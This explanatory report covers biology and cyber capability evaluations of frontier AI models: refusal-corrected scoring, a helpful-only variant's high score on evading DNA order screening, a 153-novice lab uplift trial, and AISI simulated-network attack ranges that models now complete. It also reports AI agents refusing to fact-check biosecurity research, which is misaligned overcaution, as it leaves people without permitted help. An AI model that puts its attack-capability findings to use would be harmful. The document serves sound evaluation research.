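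Model A scores higher by the first method and Model B by the second. The first score measures how much help a user would get from this version of the model, while the second is meant to estimate how well the model would do if it refused no questions. SecureBio calls the second score "refusal-corrected", which makes it sound more reliable than it is. If Model B had answered every question, it could have scored from 39% to 79%, depending on how many of the 40 missing answers were right.

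Leaving out refusals also means that the two models are scored on different sets of questions. Suppose Model A got 42 of the 60 questions that Model B answered, or 70%, and only 13 of the other 40. Model A would then be better on the questions both models answered, and its overall score would be lower only because it also attempted the other 40, which were harder. Models may well refuse harder questions more often, since the most specialised questions can also sound the most dangerous. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the models only on questions that both answered.

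Refusals affected GPT-5.5's rank on three of the four question sets. Claude Opus 4 ranked ahead of GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology test when refusals were excluded. But it refused more than half the questions, so it would have scored below 50% if refusals had counted as wrong, well behind GPT-5.5's 56.2%. Opus 4 also scored higher on the human pathogen test, but it refused over 90% of the questions, so that score is almost no evidence of how it would have done on the whole test. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the same test, so it could have scored at most 65% if refusals had counted as wrong, about the same as GPT-5.5.

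SecureBio ranks GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio, second among all the models it had tested on that benchmark. But it also lists three models with higher refusal-corrected scores: GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%). The ranking probably counts refusals as wrong. Those three models each refused about 16% of the questions, so their scores would fall to roughly 53%, 48% and 47%. If GPT-5.5's score is also refusal-corrected, it would fall to about 51%, which would put it second.

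In agent tasks, it can be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it couldn't help, then offered a safer alternative and continued until it had solved part or all of the original task. On one ABLE task, it made a refusal statement in every attempt and still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score leaves out every attempt that contains a refusal statement, so it discards some evidence of what the model can do. An evaluator who looked only at the refusal rate would overestimate how much the model had withheld.

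Refusal rates are hard to compare. On BioTIER, GPT-5.5 refused fewer hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4, but only GPT-5.4 had its external filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts after release.

Developers also change their filters after release, so a refusal rate measured at launch can soon be out of date. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on prompts that it should refuse rose from 46% to 74% between two runs, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter. Grok 4.7's rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Claude Opus 5.5 refused almost all such prompts throughout, but the share of harmless and borderline prompts it answered rose from 37.3% at the end of October to 56.7% a week later.

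Refusing too much also causes problems. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the helpful-only model

The next assessment, of GPT-5.6 Sol, dealt better with refusals because OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only variant as well as the version it expected to launch. SecureBio calls such variants "railfree". GPT-5.6 Sol went to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026.

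The launch version and the helpful-only variant differed most clearly on the task about evading DNA order checks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the launch version refused the task, as did other leading models with safeguards. The helpful-only variant got the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, and SecureBio would have learned nothing about this ability from the launch version alone. The score is less alarming than it sounds, because the approach the variant found was already known and would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

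With Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent, the launch version also beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of the four question sets, all but the human pathogen test. Without Codex, it scored about 54% on the VCT, 60% on the molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Bio. SecureBio describes the last figure as about nine points above GPT-5.5. That would put GPT-5.5 at about 59%, but its score in the April report was 53.2%. SecureBio doesn't explain the difference. It may have tested the released version of GPT-5.5 later, or used other settings, so the size of the improvement over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

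ReproBAIT, which SecureBio made with AISI, tests how well models can rebuild biological AI tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions reached on average 82% of the performance the tools' developers had published. On ABLE, it did better than any other model on every task it attempted, but it refused the planning stage. The biologists who talked to the helpful-only variant judged that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgement.

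SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER after the limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Its trained refusals on the DNA task would suggest a stronger result, so testing one kind of dangerous request isn't enough to show how a model handles all of them.

Outside testing led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026. With the external filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in a newer test of screening evasion, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test, and released the model publicly on 17 November. The versions with full safeguards had refused the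 task throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked in either case. The trained refusals are a second barrier in case somebody gets past the filters.

In other respects, the new model was not clearly better at biology than GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better on the VCT and the human pathogen test, but worse on the other two question sets. Its helpful-only variant scored 69.8% on screening evasion, slightly below the 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only variant.

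### What a high score shows about risk

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests. Writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, though they didn't conclude that the danger was small. They argued that a low score is a good sign but a high one is ambiguous, because tests nearly always leave out much of what makes real work difficult. As AISI had warned in 2024, a low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's abilities well.

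Ho and Berg considered the VCT substantially more informative than the two other public tests that companies used most. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests hazardous knowledge, often with questions like those in a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers tasks in ordinary biology research. In one part, the model looks for errors that the test's writers added to published laboratory instructions, but real attackers could look up the correct version. The VCT's questions at least cover problems that working virologists have met, and in June 2025 it was the only one of the three tests that models hadn't largely saturated.

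Two objections also apply to the VCT. Some sceptics argue that the real obstacle is physical skill, which people learn by doing and no written question can test. Others point to equipment, since well-equipped virology laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but doubted that they were decisive. Virologists who discuss the risks don't seem to treat physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in introducing stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out the risk.

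The experts who wrote the questions also differ from the beginners whom evaluators worry about. A virologist describing a failed experiment knows which details matter, while a beginner may leave out the important one or not notice that anything has failed. SecureBio accepts some of this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models themselves can help a beginner get far enough to run into such problems. Testing that claim requires a study of beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI and SecureBio, starts from the observation that good benchmark scores leave it unclear whether models help novices do better than they would with the internet alone. Mueller and Donoughe likewise call the link between scores and real-world risk an open question, so SecureBio partly agrees with its critics.

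Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes reading an evaluation like any scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. For the VCT, SecureBio measured how often models chose the answers that a few virologists had agreed on. The results are good evidence that models can offer expert-level advice on standard virology problems. Claims that a beginner could act on that advice, or that an attack has become more likely, require other evidence.

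Biology tests also saturate as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. It found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a harder group still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

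This makes it harder to dismiss rising scores as more textbook knowledge. It also means a benchmark's overall average can hide progress, because the easy questions that every model gets right dilute any improvement on the hard ones. But the link to real-world risk in RAND's finding is still a theory about the tasks, and testing it requires trials with people in a laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of one such trial and found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice.

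## Biology: a laboratory trial with 153 novices

The transcripts that Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed come from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. By then OpenAI's o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Developers could no longer point to low scores as a sign of safety, but nobody knew whether a beginner using a model could do an expert's practical work.

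Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the problem to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't prove that a person can drive. Earlier hands-on studies had been very small or very short. Active Site wanted a randomised trial, with access to the models assigned at random, so that any large difference between the groups would probably be due to the models.

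### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 adults around Boston for the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were beginners in the laboratory but not necessarily in biology.

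The trial randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the model group. The internet group could use search engines, videos and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. The model group could use the same sources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, in a fully equipped laboratory.

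The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid as a warm-up, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the "core" tasks, because building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills. Staff taught safety but not technique. Participants chose their own methods, picked materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. They didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, so completing the tasks did not show that they could build a virus alone.

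Active Site registered the design and main outcome before the trial began. It registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew who was in which group. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed those of the two groups, so the assessors couldn't tell whether a sample came from somebody with a model. The participants knew which group they were in, and some may have tried more or less hard as a result. After the trial, but before they knew the groups, the researchers lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of the original, because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original standard.

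The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that they consulted funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If the models had no effect, each of these nine people would have been about equally likely to be in either group, and four or more would have been in the model group about three times in four. The trial's P value, the exact probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect, is 0.759. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its P value is below 0.05.

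Nine finishers are too few to show that the models didn't help. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people compared with 31. It chose the number of participants to give the trial 90% power to detect a gap that large. But the tasks were much harder than the pilot work had suggested, and Hong and colleagues recalculated the power afterwards using the internet group's actual success rate.

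| Size of the real effect | Success without models | Success with models | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Models triple the odds of success | 6.6% | about 17% | 73% |
| Models double the odds of success | 6.6% | about 12% | 36% |

So the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, and could easily have missed a tripling. The last two figures may overstate the trial's ability to detect an effect, because the researchers' exact test is strict when few people succeed. With five finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result, but it had four. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the planned 90% power, Active Site would have needed roughly 350 people in each group.

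Four of the 77 novices with access to mid-2025 models finished the core tasks in eight weeks, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%. It is therefore unlikely that these models would have got a fifth or a quarter of these novices through the tasks in that time.

### Single tasks and partial progress

More people completed the individual tasks, and here the model group did slightly better on four of the five.

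| Task | Model group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 0.329 |
| Growing human cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 0.290 |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without them (P = 0.025). This P value overstates the evidence, because excluding people who dropped out makes the groups no longer purely random, and testing several tasks raises the odds that one will produce a low P value by luck.

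Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had registered. They estimated that AI models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task without an AI model, the best estimate is that 28% could do it with one, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%. They put the probability that AI models help at all at 85.5%.

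The researchers also divided the last four tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps and fell behind only at the final step of assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, which makes this lead weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead for a while. In a second analysis, which looked at how far each person got, the researchers estimated the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These results suggest that models helped beginners to get started and to get further, but the evidence that they helped anyone finish is much weaker.

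### Ten people at Los Alamos

The results of a smaller American study had looked more favorable to the models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and a chemical test confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without.

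If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their work a pilot and say it was too small for statistically significant results. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills. OpenAI supplied the models and technical help, and Los Alamos paid for the research.

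The pilot is more useful for the researchers' observations. In early sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later text version with o1 seemed to solve this, but some users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should mainly describe step by step how people use AI, because people and laboratories vary too much for formal significance tests.

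They also recommend a task that almost nobody can do without AI, since a task that most people can do leaves little room for improvement. Active Site's results show that a task can also be too hard, because researchers have little to compare when few people finish it even with a model. Trials of this size are most informative when the task is moderately difficult or has several stages that researchers can score separately.

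### Four times the odds, on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked only on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between having models and not having them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight tests, novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", which slightly overstates the increase.

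On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5% and far below the 49.2% that models scored on their own. Many novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answer.

The one exception was a long virology task, in which people without models scored 58.2% and people with them 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, which lay in finding the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests, so the result is hard to interpret.

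The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than if they had said they had no difficulty, but it is consistent with the high scores.

### Why the results differ

In the computer-based study, a model could produce the graded work itself, whereas novices in the laboratory had to carry out its advice and notice when something was going wrong. AISI also found a large effect when people only had to write instructions.

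Chance may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Expressed as an odds ratio, the laboratory trial's main result is about 0.8, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3, which barely overlaps with the computer-based study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

Bad advice was another reason. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. An expert might have spotted these errors. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right ones at similar rates. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

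The novices may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped with diagnosis. But people who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That doesn't rule out bad use as an explanation, since people who are struggling may ask more questions.

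Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it, and the internet group could watch videos too. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What forecasters expected

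The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts.

| | Internet group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
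| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have been expected to finish, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been less than one in a million. The trial could not measure the models' effect precisely, but it showed that the typical forecast was far too high. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But Parry and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between the groups, because there were only 17 virologists.

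The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. They apparently considered such trials relevant to the risk, but only one part of it.

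### Lessons for the next trial

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, concluded in a post for METR (2026) that a good trial takes longer than developers are willing to wait. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. They can't do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep it.

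Staff time was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with Righetti's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of general biology questions. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place, but each extra group needs enough people for a clear result.

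Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, where people have months to learn to use them and others build better tools around them. Developers should therefore have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters can take months to build.

A more basic objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so new models are likely to help them first. Models may have been helping trained people for years by the time they can get beginners through a hard procedure. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

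The reply is that there are many more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would attack if they could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 potential attackers, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have 0.2 on average. For the biologists to be the greater danger, each would need to be more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as the average person. That could be true for a task that almost no beginner can complete. Many people also have some training but less than a doctorate. Both novices and experts seem worth studying. Righetti wants pilot studies of experts to begin now, but expects them to be harder than studies of novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

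The models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. Active Site has said it will repeat the trial, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest thing is the November reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, the older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and the newer one gets both right.

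Better advice on assembling DNA could make a big difference, because only 26 of the 153 novices completed that task. But after seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the model group to finish in a 2026 repeat. That would be about five people in a group of 77, one more than in 2025, and a trial of the same size could not distinguish that increase from no improvement.

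## Cybersecurity: simulated networks built by the UK institute

Hacking takes place on computers, so an agent can attempt a whole attack by itself while evaluators watch how far it gets, whereas the novices in Active Site's trial had to carry out a model's advice by hand. AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. It has had to replace its tests several times, partly because models kept mastering them and partly because success on the simpler ones was weak evidence that a model could carry out a real attack.

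### From conversations to hacking puzzles

In some of AISI's cyber tests, a specialist plays an unsophisticated attacker, asks the model how to achieve some harmful aim, and follows up on any answers that look worrying. Ghanem, a researcher at the institute, describes this method in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). These conversations can reveal abilities that nobody had thought to test. But they give the specialist an impression of the model's abilities rather than a success rate, and a model that explains an attack well might still be unable to carry one out. Graded question sets like AISI's biology questions share that last weakness, and Ghanem recalls that the cyber team largely skipped them.

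The AISI team chose early on to focus on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player looks for text (the "flag") hidden on a deliberately vulnerable computer. They are quick to mark, which suits an evaluator who has only a few days with a new model. Hundreds of people may already have tried a public challenge, and their results provide a human baseline. But people often post their solutions online, so AISI also commissioned private challenges and had people attempt those.

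By July 2026 the institute had 96 of these short tasks, at four levels of difficulty. It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups those 70 by the experience they require: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and eight usually need more than ten years.

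No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but doesn't explain why the Mythos Preview score is lower than AISI's earlier figure. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the gap between the two models is within the margin of error, and that current frontier models have been fully solving the suite's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

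Even the unsolved puzzles left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Ghanem points out that they nearly always run on Linux servers, though many companies depend on Windows. The networks are tiny, every machine can usually reach every other, and there are few false trails. They rarely include a monitoring system, so a player who would have set off alarms gets the same mark as a careful one. Competition organisers also leave out long exploration because players would find it boring, but agents may get lost in exactly that kind of work.

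### Two simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. Ranges, mainly for training people, existed long before AISI wanted one, but Ghanem found that most steered the player towards one particular weakness. Others suited older kinds of AI. Most of the engineers who could have built a realistic one were busy defending real networks.

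A program can generate ranges from a stock of weaknesses, but it is hard to make such a network coherent, so that what an agent learns in one place helps it understand what it finds in another. AISI therefore built its ranges by hand. It runs many virtual machines on powerful servers, so it can use different operating systems and control exactly which machines can communicate.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network. The other early range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The American security company SpecterOps helped design and build both ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising such networks to other customers,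 quotes AISI thanking the company.

AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at a range, then reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reached the end. Counting steps is a form of the partial credit that AISI recommended in 2024. Its drawback is that the steps come in sequence, so a model that is stuck at step 8 gets no credit for being able to do step 20. AISI also accepts that step counts alone can't explain why a model stalled. The model may lack a hacking skill, or it may have lost track of a long job.

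Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower simulation in April 2026. It got stuck in the part that involves ordinary IT systems, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### Fourteen hours or twenty

Published estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert differ. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's research paper on the two ranges, gives 14 hours. A few weeks later, AISI's post on Mythos Preview gave 20 hours, and the institute has used that figure since. CAISI (2026), the American institute, also uses it in a joint assessment with AISI. None of these publications explains the change. Given the two estimates, it seems safest to say that the attack would take an expert two or three working days.

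The paper's figures also show that the last steps take much longer than the earlier ones. The best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the paper equates that to less than half of the work, about six of the 14 hours. An expert would therefore need an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

### From two steps to thirty-two

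AISI first compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never got past three.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Since three attempts covered every step, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only a little more than the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged with the same budget. Much of the improvement therefore came from a few attempts that got past the stage where others stalled, rather than from steady progress in every attempt.

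AISI then received a later checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump between versions of one model, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a single test before release.

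Sources differ slightly on how many times GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. Digital Watch, summarising AISI's original evaluation, reports two full completions in ten attempts, while AISI's May post gives three. GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower in the original evaluation.

| Model tested on The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | None |
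| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

According to CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed the range by July 2026, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight, completed it in one of ten. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole attack on average. Three months after the first success, the range was becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

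Earlier open-weight models were well behind. On the ranges, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model when AISI tested it, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. On the short tasks, it matched closed models that were four months older. AISI is less confident in the comparison on the ranges because it has only a few ranges but many short tasks.

### What ten attempts can establish

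The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier one. Ten attempts each are far too few to establish that the later checkpoint was twice as good.

The exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%, and for six in ten from about 26% to 88%. A true success rate of 45%, for example, is compatible with both results. One can also calculate an approximate interval for the difference between the two rates. Its standard error is

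√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.21

and the 95% interval is the observed difference of 0.30, plus or minus 1.96 times that. This gives a range from −0.12 to 0.72. The later checkpoint could be 72 percentage points better or 12 points worse. If the two were in fact equally good, chance would share out nine successes at least this much in the later one's favour about 18% of the time.

AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. At roughly $85 an attempt, the price AISI paid for a full run with Opus 4.6, that would cost $3,400 per checkpoint. A government can probably afford this, but time may be a bigger obstacle, since each attempt can take many hours and access before release is short.

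The small number of attempts matters much less for the claim that a model can complete the attack at all, since one genuine success is enough to show that. Dozens of attempts by earlier models had produced none. The first completions of Cooling Tower also make it more plausible that the later checkpoint was better than the earlier one. But if the earlier checkpoint had also had ten attempts there, and the two were equally capable, chance would still produce a result of three completions to none about one time in ten.

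A hundred attempts at The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network of similar difficulty. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, introduces a set of open ranges that other researchers can use. It also reports that models' results vary greatly from run to run, so this variation isn't unique to AISI's networks.

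### Why a token limit hides ability

A token budget has to cover an agent's mistakes and its efforts to recover from them, and an attempt that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the agent was about to succeed. This hardly mattered for older agents, because they soon lost track of what they were doing and mostly used a bigger budget to take more aimless steps.

That changed around November 2025. AISI, working with the cybersecurity firm Irregular, gave agents up to 50 million tokens per short task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. Older models gained less, so a low limit understates the progress between generations.

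Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the two ranges by up to 59%. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the lower limit and, as AISI reports, 16 with the higher one, which is consistent with a relative increase of 59% (to 15.6 steps). The operator needed more money but no special skill to gain these six or so steps.

The gains are logarithmic, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of steps. With ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps. If this pattern held, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 70 billion tokens, costing more than $50,000, to reach step 32. The pattern might not hold, since the last steps are the longest. But Mythos Preview completed the attack with 100 million tokens, so improving the model helped far more than increasing the token budget.

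Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expects it would have done better with more, so the result is a lower estimate of what the model can do.

To decide how large the budget should be, Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a limit of $2 per attempt gives one success in 100, each success costs $200. A limit of $10 might give one success in five, or $50 per success, and a limit of $40 only one in four, or $160 per success. An attacker with these choices would pick the $10 limit, and an evaluator who wants to know what an attack would cost might do the same.

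AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 each on average, so the expense comes from running many tasks several times. The institute warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect of bigger token budgets but too small to give precise success rates. It also warns that the effect may not extend beyond cybersecurity, and results from METR suggest that it doesn't hold for all software tasks.

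### Time horizons

Success rates on tests of different difficulty are hard to compare, so AISI uses METR's method, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, so evaluators can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, called its time horizon. AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the model should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's short tasks and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens.

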